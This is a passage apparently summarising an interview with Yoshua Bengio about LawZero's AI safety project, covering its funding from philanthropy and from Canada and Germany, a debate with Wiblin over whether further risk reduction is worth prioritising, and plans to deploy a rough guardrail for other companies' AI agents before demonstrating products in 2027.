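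Funding is less of an obstacle than it was. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about US\$35 million from philanthropy. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C\$300 million from Canada and Germany. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership. Bengio considers funding on this scale enough for a proof of concept, but companies or governments would have to pay for a system that matches the leading models.

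Wiblin also questioned whether the work should be a priority. He argued that if current practice carried a 50% risk of disaster and ordinary safety work could cut that to 10%, removing the last 10 points would be worth only a quarter as much as the first reduction. Bengio replied that both efforts can go ahead together, that LawZero's costs are a small fraction of what the companies spend, and that even a 1% risk is unacceptable to him.

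Speed may matter more than cost, since a guarantee for a future system doesn't protect against the models that companies release in the meantime. Bengio plans to start with a rough version that doesn't meet all the theorem's conditions, use it as a guardrail for other companies' agents, and strengthen it later. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.
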